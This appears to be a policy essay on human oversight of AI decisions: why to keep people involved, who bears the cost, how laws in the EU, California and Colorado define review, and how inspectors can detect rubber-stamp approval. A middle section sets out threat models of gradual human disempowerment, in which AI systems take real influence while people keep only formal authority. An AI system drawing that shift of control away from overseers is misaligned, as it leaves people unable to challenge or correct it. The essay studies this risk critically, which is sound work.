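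The claim is also weaker for some decisions than others. Crootof and colleagues suggest that it may be right to keep a human judge in sentencing even if an algorithm predicts reoffending better. Predicting which sewers need maintenance raises few concerns about dignity.

### Keeping skills in reserve

One reason to keep people in a process is that they may need to take over when the AI system fails, and they are likely to do it badly if they have lost the skill. This reason can become stronger as AI improves, because people get less practice. But there is little point in preserving a skill that nobody would use in an emergency. For example, if a hospital can switch to a second, independent system within minutes, its staff may not need to be able to do the whole task themselves.

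Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulated compulsory practice. In their model, *H* is people's capability on a scale from 0 to 1 and *D* is the share of their work that they delegate to AI. Capability changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The first part is learning, which comes only from the work people still do themselves, 1 − *D*, and is very slow when they have almost no skill to build on. The small constant ε lets people relearn from near zero skill. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI system is more capable than they are and when others around them delegate.

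The practice runs used 100 simulated people over 200 time steps, repeated 50 times, with an AI capability of 0.9. People's capability settled at 0.159 without a policy and at 0.305 with one day in five free of AI. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct but makes the result sound better than it is, because 0.305 is still well below 0.5, the level they treat as resilient. One day in ten gave 0.218, three in ten gave 0.418, and two in five gave 0.528, the only result above that level.

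This result comes from a model, not from field data. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate for each of four fields from a single measurement, and a model with an adjustable rate can always match one measurement. One of the four measurements comes from the contested colonoscopy study. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on a simulator task as a 38% loss of capability, a rough conversion at best. They acknowledge that the evidence supports the model's rates of decay but has not confirmed the thresholds it predicts. The simulation gives a reason to test compulsory practice and to suspect that a token amount will do little, but it does not justify writing the figure of one day in five into a rule.

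Aviation regulators have more experience with the problem but have been less precise about the solution. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended that pilots switch off the autopilot and fly by hand when their workload is low, according to NBAA (2013), a business aviation association. The FAA's later safety alert on manual flying proficiency, *SAFO 17007* (2017), asks airlines to encourage manual flying both in training and on ordinary flights, with crews weighing the risks to choose suitable moments, according to Werfelman (2017). Europe's aviation safety agency was more cautious. EASA (2013) also encouraged manual flying, but wanted a careful assessment of the conditions for practising it on commercial flights and saw no need for a binding directive.

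The American alerts recommend practice but don't require it, and they set no quota like the one in the simulation, although Park and colleagues say they effectively make practice mandatory. The timing of the practice is the more useful lesson, because pilots practise when a mistake is least likely to hurt anyone, whereas a hospital with a fixed AI-free day would withdraw the system from whichever patients came in that day.

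Practice also has to cover the skills that fade quickly without it, which according to FAA (2016) include navigation and recognising a failure. Holding an aircraft level by hand for ten minutes does little for these skills unless the crew also has to work out where the aircraft is or what has gone wrong. Similarly, a radiologist who approves an AI system's reports all week gets practice at approving reports, but she would learn more from reading scans before seeing the system's output.

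This reason therefore calls for regular practice without the AI system, and reviewing its outputs is a poor substitute. Park and colleagues estimate that this lowers productivity by about 20% on practice days, or about 4% over a five-day week with one such day. Their estimate excludes any harm from worse decisions. Simulators and old cases with known answers avoid that harm and take only staff time, so they should come first. For skills that need real patients, teaching hospitals are a reasonable precedent. They let trainees operate because later patients will need surgeons, and a supervisor can step in if something goes wrong. An AI system could supervise a practice session by checking the doctor's answer before anyone acts on it.

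### Paid work

Protecting jobs also remains a reason to keep a person in the process as AI improves, because better AI makes the worry about jobs more pressing. This reason hardly depends on how well the reviewer performs. Crootof and colleagues point out that a worker in the warm body role fulfils the rule's purpose simply by being present. They also observe that professions tend to present this aim as a concern about errors. The American Medical Association, for example, prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which emphasises assisting doctors over replacing them. The term is not dishonest, since doctors do correct errors. But a legislature concerned about errors could require better software instead, and it may never consider that option if nobody admits that jobs are at stake.

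The legal scholar Frank Pasquale openly defends this aim. He argues that meaningful work matters for people's self-worth and for how communities govern themselves. He adds that wages are more than a cost, because workers spend them and so keep the economy going. The argument about wages is a better reason to give people money than to keep them in any particular process, since people also spend welfare payments. Money can't replace meaningful work as easily, but the argument about meaning doesn't support a job approving outputs that need no approval, and the person doing that job would probably be the first to notice that it was unnecessary.

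If a legislature wants to protect jobs, it should require work that people can do without making decisions worse. Radiologists could spend more time explaining results to patients and leave the final reading of routine scans to the AI system. Whoever buys the service pays the wages, as with rules about rail crews and petrol attendants, but no patient receives a worse diagnosis. Retraining or income support may be cheaper still, and taxpayers fund them, so the cost does not fall mainly on the sick. These measures may not give people the purpose that Pasquale wants to preserve.

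### Institutions that depend on people

Kulveit and colleagues offer the most ambitious reason for keeping people involved. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers, whose wages let them be customers. Governments that depend on taxes need productive citizens who are willing to cooperate. Even the worst regimes of the past depended on people, which left those people some influence and helped bring down regimes that failed to meet their basic needs.

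If AI systems did most of the work, institutions would lose this practical reason to serve people. People would also be less able to steer institutions deliberately, because a strike has little effect if the employer does not need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on natural resource income and become less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need.

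This reason becomes stronger as AI improves, since better AI removes the dependence. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly historical analogies. The comparison with resource-rich states, for instance, concerns who funds the state, so it provides little evidence about whether having a person approve benefit claims keeps the state responsive.

Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as a possible remedy, along with taxes on AI revenue that could subsidise human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because of competitive pressure and evasion, but think stopgaps could be important steps towards something more robust.

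A token role would not be useful even as a stopgap. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe a future in which politicians formally make decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) explains how this might happen. Institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and delegate more. People then lose the ability to challenge what the AI systems do, which makes their power harder to restore. Meanwhile, citizens could still be voting and reviewers signing forms.

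To tell a real role from a token one, it helps to ask what would happen if the people in it refused. If no eviction can go ahead without an official's signature, officials can stop evictions by refusing to sign, at least until the government replaces them. A reviewer has no such power if the system treats her silence as approval. This difference suggests that this reason calls for people in a fairly small number of powerful positions, such as judges, legislators and senior officials, who can refuse and who get some of their information from outside the AI system. Thousands of people checking routine claims would add much less influence.

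However, dependence created by law is weaker than a factory's dependence on workers, because a parliament can repeal a rule that requires a person's signature. Kulveit and colleagues raise the related problem that using the state to protect people's economic position makes them more dependent on the state just as the state needs them less. Keeping people in control for this reason also has the broadest drawbacks, because a society forgoes some of the benefits of AI wherever it does so. Faster and more representative democratic procedures, which Kulveit and colleagues also propose, might protect people's influence while giving up fewer of those benefits, but they are no better tested than human oversight.

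### The people who bear the cost

Most of the reasons above require somebody to accept a worse decision for a benefit that goes largely to others. Crootof and colleagues observe that protecting doctors' jobs may be good, but not if those doctors injure more patients. Keeping human lorry drivers could likewise mean more accidents and more expensive deliveries.

Suppose that in some country automated lorries would kill 20 people a year, while lorries with human drivers kill 30. A law that keeps the drivers to protect their jobs then causes ten more deaths a year. The people who die did not agree to this, and many of them would not have been in a lorry. Even the drivers would probably refuse to keep their jobs on these terms if they knew which family would lose someone, and the law seems tolerable only because nobody knows in advance who the ten will be.

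If one hospital chooses to require human review and gets worse results, patients can go to another. A law requiring review at every hospital in the country protects careful organisations from being undercut, but it also leaves patients with no alternative unless they can afford treatment abroad.

The objection is weaker where the people at risk also receive the benefit. A claimant who chooses a human decision accepts the risk for herself, and patients gain from a safeguard that prevents a disaster worse than the errors it adds. The objection is strongest against using review to protect jobs or preserve people's influence over institutions, because an injured patient may get nothing noticeable in return. Supporters of those aims might reply that everybody benefits when people still have work and influence. That is a fair answer to someone who pays slightly more for insurance, but a poor one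 to a patient whose cancer the reviewer wrongly dismissed.

#### Compensation

The state, or the organisations that want the rule, could compensate the people the rule harms. This works reasonably well when the harm is financial. If human review delays a benefit by two weeks or gets the amount wrong, the agency can pay what it owes with interest.

Compensation works badly for injuries and deaths, partly because money cannot bring anybody back and partly because nobody can tell whom the rule harmed. In the lorry example, ten of the 30 deaths would not have happened without the law, but nobody knows which ten. Each death has, on average, a one-in-three chance of being one of them. The state could pay every family a third of the full amount, or pay all 30 in full and spend three times as much as the law's own victims would require. Either policy would force the government to publish an estimate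 of how many people its rule kills. A government that is unwilling to publish this estimate should reconsider the rule.

#### Keeping the rule to low-harm tasks

A legislature could require human involvement only where mistakes do little damage. If the goal is to preserve jobs, this is often the best option, because there is plenty of useful work in which mistakes are easy to fix. It can also help people maintain their skills, as long as the low-risk cases use the same skills as the dangerous ones, as when a pilot flies manually during a calm stretch of a flight.

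The reply fails where the reason for keeping a person involved depends on the decision being serious. People rarely demand a human judge for a parking fine, but they do for a prison sentence. If AI systems ran the courts, the army and the tax office, human control over low-harm tasks would do little to keep institutions dependent on people. The harm can also be hard to predict from the task. A late benefit payment is a nuisance for a claimant with savings, but it can cause another to lose her home.

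#### Reserving aims and appeals for people

The most promising reply is to let the AI system decide ordinary cases while people set its aims and hear appeals. Most patients and claimants then get the more accurate decision, and those who dispute theirs can turn to a person with real authority. This arrangement also fits the legitimacy argument, which is mainly about who can challenge and change the rules.

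An appeal helps only people who know about the decision against them. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system Michigan used to find fraud in unemployment insurance. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many recipients did not monitor, charged people with fraud if they failed to reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of the accusations that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so review may not explain the whole gap, and we can infer little about accurate systems from one this bad. Before imposing a serious penalty, though, an agency should at least confirm that the person has received notice and give her time to respond.

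Appeals also come too late for anything irreversible, such as an operation on the wrong organ, so they can't replace a safeguard against rare disasters. People who hear only appeals may gradually lose the skill to judge them, because they no longer see ordinary cases. The people who set the aims have a similar problem if they rely on the AI system to understand the options. They need some independent knowledge of what it does, for example from examining a random sample of cases themselves. A few appeal officers and senior managers will not provide many jobs, so other policies would have to address the concern about paid work.

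These limits are narrower than the failures of having a person review every case, so anyone who wants a person to approve each decision in a high-harm task that AI does better should bear the burden of proof. They should be able to say which reason requires the rule and why patients or claimants should accept worse results. A rule with two purposes may also need two people, since the manager who answers for a system is seldom the best person to watch it for signs of failure.

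| Reason | Form of involvement | Main cost and who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Catching rare failures and breaches of authority | On the loop with a way to stop the system; in the loop only before irreversible actions | Delays and false alarms, borne by users |
| Someone to answer for the decision | Over the loop, as a senior manager who can suspend the system and handles complaints | The manager's time and legal risk, borne by the organisation |
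| Claim to be judged by a human being | In the loop on request, or always in decisions such as sentencing; appeals elsewhere | More errors, borne by the person judged and sometimes by the public |
| Reserve skills | Regular practice without AI, in simulators or on low-risk cases first | Staff time, borne by the organisation; worse decisions if practice uses real cases |
| Paid work | Useful tasks that do not lower the quality of decisions | Wages, borne by customers or taxpayers |
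| Institutions' dependence on people | Powerful positions over the loop, and vetoes over a few major decisions | Lost benefits of AI, borne by society as a whole |

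## Writing the requirement into law

Once drafters know what purpose the human reviewer serves, they need wording that an organisation can't satisfy with a ten-second approval. They must specify which decisions the rule covers, how much reliance on AI triggers it, what the reviewer must do and with what resources, what the affected person learns, and who is exempt. Legislators and regulators in the European Union, California and Colorado have made these choices differently.

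| Law | Decisions covered | What triggers it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based "solely" on automated processing | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Uses that the Act lists as high-risk | Any use of such a system | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care | Technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
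| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Decisions in seven areas, including lending and employment | Output that "materially influences" the decision | 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | An employer that "primarily relies" on the output | 1 July 2027 |

The AI Act's dates are later than its authors intended. An amending regulation postponed them in 2026, as Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains.

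Colorado's timetable is less certain. The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). But Elon Musk's xAI had already sued over the 2024 law that SB 26-189 replaced, and the US Justice Department joined the case. In April 2026 a federal court limited enforcement at both sides' request, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026).

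The order also covers the replacement law. According to Legal 500, it protects companies from enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to suspend the law. xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to make that request, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that the company may not do so. The order doesn't invalidate the law, so lenders and employers should still prepare to comply in January, even though the state may never be able to act on their earliest violations.

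### Which decisions the rule covers

Article 22 of the GDPR sets a general standard, so it can cover decisions that nobody foresaw when it was adopted in 2016. But a company and a claimant can argue for years about whether an effect was "significant".

A list is clearer but easier to avoid. California's SB 947 covers only discipline and termination. If software cuts a worker's shifts from five a week to one, her employer can argue that this is not discipline, even if she has to leave. The law also protects only employees, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026) points out, so it does not cover a delivery driver who works as a contractor. According to a California Legislature analysis, the June version of the bill also covered "deactivation", which means cutting a worker off from an app.

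Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* combines a list of seven areas of life with a test of effects. Its definition of an "adverse outcome" includes terms so much worse than other people's that they effectively deny access. Without that clause, a lender could avoid the law by offering unwanted applicants a loan at 60% interest instead of refusing them.

### How much reliance on AI triggers the duty

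A legal requirement for human involvement is weakest when it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as in Article 22 of the GDPR. If a bank's software refuses a loan and an employee clicks to confirm, the bank can claim that the decision was not based solely on automated processing. European data protection authorities reject this argument when the employee had no real influence, but Article 22 does not define how much influence is enough.

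The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have denied making any decision, and the lender could not have explained how the agency calculated the score.

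A token approval at the bank therefore no longer exempts the score from Article 22. What counts as "strongly" remains open. This case was easy because the German court that referred it had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. A high rate of agreement won't always show that a bank relies strongly on the score, because a careful loan officer would also agree with an accurate score most of the time.

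California's privacy rules have a similar weakness. Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation* explains that they apply only to technology that wholly or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company that adds a human reviewer can therefore avoid the duties to notify people and let them opt out, so it has a strong reason to add one in name only. To limit this, the rules count only reviewers who understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision, which excludes someone who approves a case in ten seconds without opening the file.

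SB 947 bans sole reliance on software and requires corroboration when an employer "primarily relies" on it. An employer that relies on it less has no duty to corroborate or to notify the worker. The statute does not define "primarily relies," and National Law Review (2026) predicts litigation over the phrase. A manager could glance at a personnel file and state that the software was one factor among several. If nobody challenges that claim, the worker may never learn that software was involved. Under the bill's April version, described in another California Legislature analysis, output that merely "assists" a decision would have triggered review.

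The enacted law partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the output, or that it followed the rules on review and notice. But the clause appears to contain a drafting error. In the copy of the statute on the CalMatters Digital Democracy website, the burden shifts once an employer has used the system for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the rest of the law no longer covers deactivation. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift for dismissals. That argument should probably fail, because the same sentence later mentions termination and both law firms' summaries treat dismissals as covered.

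Colorado has the broadest trigger, which is that an AI output materially influences a decision. This means the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Adding a reviewer does not end the company's duties. According to Jackson Lewis' *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the October draft of the state's rules went further. If a manager saw a score and her decision matched it, the draft presumed that the score had influenced her, even if she had also interviewed every candidate.

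Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers at the public hearing on 26 October wanted the test to depend on actual reliance instead. They have a point, since a good manager and a good tool will often agree independently. But wrongly presuming influence only gives the applicant a notice and a chance to request review, both of which she loses if the employer's account is wrongly accepted. A presumption also encourages managers to adopt the useful habit of recording their decisions before they see the score, which can show their independence.

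### What the reviewer must do

The GDPR allows some fully automated decisions, such as those necessary for a contract, but gives the person affected a right to "obtain human intervention", express their view and contest the result. It doesn't specify what the intervening employee must do, so the employee could read the complaint, leave the decision unchanged and send a standard letter.

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly governs how developers build a system. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank could meet both requirements by buying a system with an override function and appointing a trained employee who never uses it. The requirements suit a person on the loop,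 who needs the ability to intervene, but they do much less to ensure that anyone considers an individual case.

The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Because the checks must be separate, the second person cannot simply countersign. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

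The final text of SB 947 requires the employer to "direct a human to corroborate the decision", while the April and June versions required an "independent investigation". The final text lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output, so she can repeat the software's mistake and still comply with the law. A drafter could reduce this risk by requiring at least one source of evidence that the software did not use.

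The law bars the employer from using an output for the decision if the employer can't corroborate it or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The reviewer doesn't have to prove that the employee deserves to stay, and the employer can't treat her silence as approval.

Colorado gives the fullest description of the reviewer's task. The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". Primary evidence would be, for example, an applicant's payslips rather than the software's summary of them. It is hard to establish whether a reviewer has defaulted, because one who confirms 98 refusals out of 100 may have checked them all and found the software right. Written reasons help to distinguish a reviewer who checked from one who defaulted. The August draft of the rules required reasons specific to the evidence in the case,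 according to Duane Morris (2026).

Stronger wording makes review more likely to be real, but real review can lower accuracy. A reviewer told not to default to the output may give it too little weight, as the radiologists in the X-ray study did. Colorado's definition suits a law meant to give people a human decision. If the legislature mainly wants fewer errors, it should also require evidence that review reduces them.

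### What the reviewer needs

Colorado's statute requires the reviewer to have training, the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. Developers must supply the company with documentation, which matters because a lender that buys its software often can't explain it without help. Developers may still withhold trade secrets. SCHUFA relied on trade secrecy when it declined to tell the woman in its case how it weighted her data.

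SB 947 requires only "a human", who could be the manager who wants the dismissal or a clerk who reports to that manager. Colorado's August draft required, whenever feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision and is not a subordinate of the person who did. It also protected the reviewer from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers. For a dismissal, these conditions probably matter more than technical training, since a reviewer who understands the evidence may still be afraid to disagree with the boss.

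The same draft barred the reviewer from using automated decision-making technology, which keeps a second scoring system from making her decision. But the statute excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, so she could apparently still have a language model condense a long file. If the summary left out the one document that helped the applicant, she would miss that evidence while still complying with the ban.

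None of the five laws sets a minimum time for each case, although giving reviewers too little time is one of the easiest ways to make review a formality. Colorado's draft required companies to record when reviews took place and to finish them within 45 days, but that deadline protects applicants from delay and does not ensure that anyone examines their cases. A fixed minimum would be crude, because some cases take only two minutes and a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A limit on the number of cases per reviewer would work better, along with a ban on rewarding reviewers for how many they approve.

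### What the affected person learns

Under SB 947, an employer must give an employee written notice when she learns of her dismissal. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. It must also state whom she can contact and that the employer may not retaliate. It need not name the reviewer or explain what the reviewer examined or why the reviewer agreed, so an employer can use the same sentence about the review in every letter.

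The employee can ask for a description of her own data, but earlier versions promised her a copy of the last 12 months of it. A description such as "productivity data from handheld devices" may be accurate, but it won't help her find a mistake in her records.

Colorado requires a notice before the company uses the technology and a fuller explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The August draft would have made companies describe the role of any human reviewer and give specific principal reasons for the outcome, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026). A company that couldn't explain how the software influenced the decision would not have complied. Such detail makes it riskier for companies to have people review decisions in name only. An applicant can't do much with "a person reviewed your application", but if the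 lender claims that an analyst compared her payslips with her tax return, she can point out that she never sent a tax return.

California's privacy rules require a company's advance notice to explain how it would decide without the technology. This helps applicants who can opt out, because they can find out whether doing so would mean a careful interview or a six-week wait.

### Which exceptions apply

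An exception can defeat a rule's purpose. California lets a company refuse an opt-out from automated decisions if it offers an appeal to a qualified human reviewer. This is sensible because most people get a quicker decision and those who object can still reach a person. But it does not protect people who need a human to step in before the decision takes effect, such as a tenant who would lose a flat while waiting for the appeal.

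SB 947 exempts workers under a collective agreement that clearly waives the law, sets their pay and conditions, and protects them from algorithmic management. Workers who give up the right this way are at least represented in the negotiation. The law also exempts automated systems that employers need to meet certain federal aircraft and defence obligations.

Colorado's main exception is part of the right itself, because a company owes meaningful human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That wording alone would let a lender refuse every request by citing the cost of staff. The adopted rules put the burden on the company, which must support a refusal with specific evidence. The factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost and technical feasibility of review, and whether qualified people are available. The August draft also presumed review to be reasonable when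 the outcome was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

Even with this burden, the right may shrink as AI improves, because each correction becomes more expensive for the company as errors become rarer. The August draft listed the value of reviewing the evidence as a factor, so a lender with very accurate software would have a stronger case for refusing. That is reasonable if the right exists to correct errors, but not if it exists because people are entitled to a human answer.

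Colorado's right to review also excludes whole sectors. The law treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to a separate state law on algorithms and unfair discrimination. Most health-care organisations under the federal privacy law HIPAA are exempt except as employers. The statute lists essential government services as a covered area, but according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the Department of Law's October cover letter said the law does not apply to state and local governments. Someone claiming government benefits may therefore have less protection than someone applying for a car loan.

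### A dismissal under SB 947

Suppose that in September 2027 a California warehouse uses software to measure how many items each employee picks per hour. The target is 90. One employee averages 62 for a month, and the software recommends dismissing her. Her manager has no other complaint about her and wants to follow the recommendation.

He can't rely solely on the software, and since he has no other grounds, he is relying on it primarily. The employer must therefore direct a reviewer to corroborate the decision. At minimum, she could spend a minute opening the scanner log, confirming that the average is 62 and signing. Crowell & Moring believe that rubber-stamping would not satisfy the statute, and they are probably right. But this reviewer did check something, and the statute allows her to use the data behind the output.

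A better reviewer asks the shift supervisor, who says the employee's scanner has been missing about one item in three, so her true rate was about 93. The reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, and the employer may no longer use it to dismiss her. The employer could still dismiss her for another lawful reason that doesn't depend on the output.

If the review had confirmed the low rate, the employer would have had to give her the written notice when it told her she was dismissed. She could then have asked for a description of her data, but SB 947 gives her no right to a second review. The only required check happens before she has a chance to mention the scanner. A clause could have required the reviewer to hear from the employee first, which would have taken the employer perhaps fifteen minutes.

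### A refused loan under SB 26-189

A Colorado resident applies for a car loan in February 2027. The lender has posted a notice that it uses automated technology. Its software scores her below the cut-off, and the lender refuses her application without anyone looking at it. Colorado law allows this because a human reviewer's duties begin only when the applicant asks for a review.

Within 30 days, the lender must explain the decision in plain language, describe the software's role and tell her how to exercise her rights. It can combine this information with the notice that federal credit law already requires, if the combined notice satisfies both laws. She requests her data and finds that the software recorded her monthly income as $2,500 instead of $5,200. She sends her payslips and asks for a correction and a human review.

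The lender may decline the review only if it can show with specific evidence that a review would not be commercially reasonable. That would be difficult here, since the applicant has identified a plain error that a trained loan officer could check quickly. The reviewer must look at the payslips, understand the main factors behind the score and have the power to grant the loan. The reviewer must then reconsider the application without assuming the original refusal was right, but may still refuse it, for example because the applicant's other debts are too large.

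A nominal reviewer could enter the corrected income, run the software again and forward the new result. That would fix the data, but if nobody considered the application itself, the applicant would not have had the review the statute defines. The August draft would also have required written reasons, a reply within 45 days of the request and a reviewer independent of the original decision. A lender should check those details against the adopted rules, since the department revised the draft after reviewing more than sixty comments.

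A lender could meet the draft's deadlines and still take 30 days to explain the refusal and 45 to review it. By then, someone else may have bought the car. The draft would have suspended an adverse outcome during the review where possible, which would have helped a borrower facing repossession but not an applicant who had been refused a loan.

### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that better wording can't fix most of these laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the software's advice, and some required "meaningful" human input. He found that all of them relied on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the research suggests they do badly.

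Green's second criticism is that these policies do harm even when everyone follows them. A promise of oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to catch the error. On this view, using an unreliable fraud detector with a reviewer is worse than publicly debating whether to use it at all, because the reviewer makes that debate seem unnecessary.

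The evidence on overrides and automation bias supports the claim that people often can't oversee the software effectively. The claim about legitimacy is harder to prove because it requires knowing that an agency would have rejected the software if it couldn't promise oversight. It is still plausible for unpopular systems, where officials need something reassuring to tell the public.

Before adopting an algorithm, Green would require an agency to justify using one for that decision and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the case, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it. An agency could not claim that its reviewers make the system safe unless it could show that they catch errors.

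None of the newer laws meets this standard. Colorado's does almost the opposite, because a company needs evidence to refuse a review but doesn't have to show that its reviews work. SB 947 doesn't require testing whether corroboration catches mistakes. California's privacy rules include a hiring exception that depends on whether the software works and avoids unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't require any test of the reviewer.

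The AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence that human oversight works. Before selling a high-risk system, developers must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, including effective oversight. Before first using the system, public bodies and some private users must describe their oversight arrangements as part of an assessment of its effects on people's rights. But an agency can accurately describe a reviewer, her training and her override button without knowing whether she has ever improved a decision. The missing step is to test her on cases with known answers.

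Green's proposal has its own difficulty when AI is better than people. Suppose a benefits office decides 88% of claims correctly without software, the software alone would decide 95% correctly, and the software with a reviewer would decide 93% correctly. The office can't show that oversight improves the software's decisions. If the law therefore forbade the software, claimants would be left with the least accurate of the three options. If the law required a reviewer anyway, accuracy would be two points lower than with the software alone. Green's test makes more sense if the office can also argue for the software without claiming that oversight makes it accurate, and the public can then judge the software on its error rate, its appeals process and who answers for mistakes.

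Some purposes of human review also need a different kind of proof. An agency that keeps a reviewer to catch rare failures can test her on planted examples, though these won't cover failures nobody has imagined. If she is there to listen to claimants, the agency should show that she has time to listen and that she sometimes changes her decisions after hearing them. Small agencies could share the cost of these tests when they use the same software for similar cases.

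A legislature could write this into law without adopting Green's whole procedure: "An agency may present human review as a safeguard only if it has stated the purpose of the review, tested reviewers under normal working conditions and published the results." An agency whose reviewers failed could still propose the software, but it would have to justify the software without relying on their review.

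## Checking compliance and enforcing the requirement

An inspector cannot rely on the hypothetical insurer's log of approvals, because meaningful and nominal review leave the same entries. The inspector needs other records, preferably ones the insurer cannot easily invent afterwards.

### Signs of nominal review

Caseload is the easiest thing to check, because the inspector needs only the payroll and the number of claims. Spending ten minutes on each of the month's 10,000 claims takes about 1,667 hours, roughly the work of ten full-time reviewers. If the insurer employs two, they cannot have spent ten minutes on each claim, even if the log records that they did. Employing ten doesn't prove that the reviews took place, since the reviewers may spend most of the day on other work, such as answering the phone.

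The time between opening a case and deciding it is more direct evidence, but the average can mislead. A reviewer who spends an hour on each of ten claims and one second on each of 990 others averages 37 seconds, although she has ignored nearly all of them. The inspector should therefore look at the whole spread of times. Short times are more informative than long ones, because nobody can read a medical report in two seconds, while a long time may only mean that the reviewer left the report open during lunch.

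Access logs record which documents the reviewer opened before she decided. If she confirmed a refusal without opening the medical report, she cannot have weighed it. However, she may have opened a document without reading it, and the inspector has to know which documents matter for the decision. For a simple claim, the reviewer may need only one invoice.

The override rate is harder to interpret. If the insurer's AI system is wrong on 600 claims a month and the reviewers override nothing, they have either missed every error or not looked. If the system were wrong on one claim in 10,000, a month without overrides would not be surprising. The inspector therefore needs an independent estimate of the system's accuracy before he can learn much from the rate.

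He can also have experts decide a sample of the overridden claims again. The insurer's careful reviewer made 556 overrides, of which 180, or 32%, were correct. That is poor accuracy but good evidence that she examined the claims, since someone who overrode claims at random would be correct only 6% of the time, the system's error rate. This check doesn't cover the claims she approved, so a reviewer who overrode three glaring errors a month and ignored everything else would get a perfect score.

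Any of these measures becomes less useful once reviewers know that their employer will be judged on it alone. Suppose a regulator required the insurer to override 556 claims a month, the number that careful review produced. Reviewers who did not want to read the files could meet the quota by picking 556 at random. They would fix about 33 errors and overturn about 523 correct decisions, and the insurer would make about 1,089 wrong decisions a month, compared with 796 under careful review and 600 with no review.

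The measures are much harder to fake when used together. A reviewer pretending to be careful would have to open the right documents, wait a plausible time and override wrong outputs far more often than she would by chance, which would require most of the work of reviewing.

An inspector should also ask what the organisation rewards and punishes. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes internal documents from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. An algorithm predicted how many days of rehabilitation each patient would need. The company's target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that account is right, the staff might have read every file carefully and still had little authority to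 depart from the prediction.

Successful appeals are also evidence, but they come from an unrepresentative sample. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. These figures justify an inspection, but patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from the reversals how many of the 99,800 unappealed denials were wrong.

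### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the American health insurer Cigna denied certain claims. Its system, PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), checked whether Cigna accepted each test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim went to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

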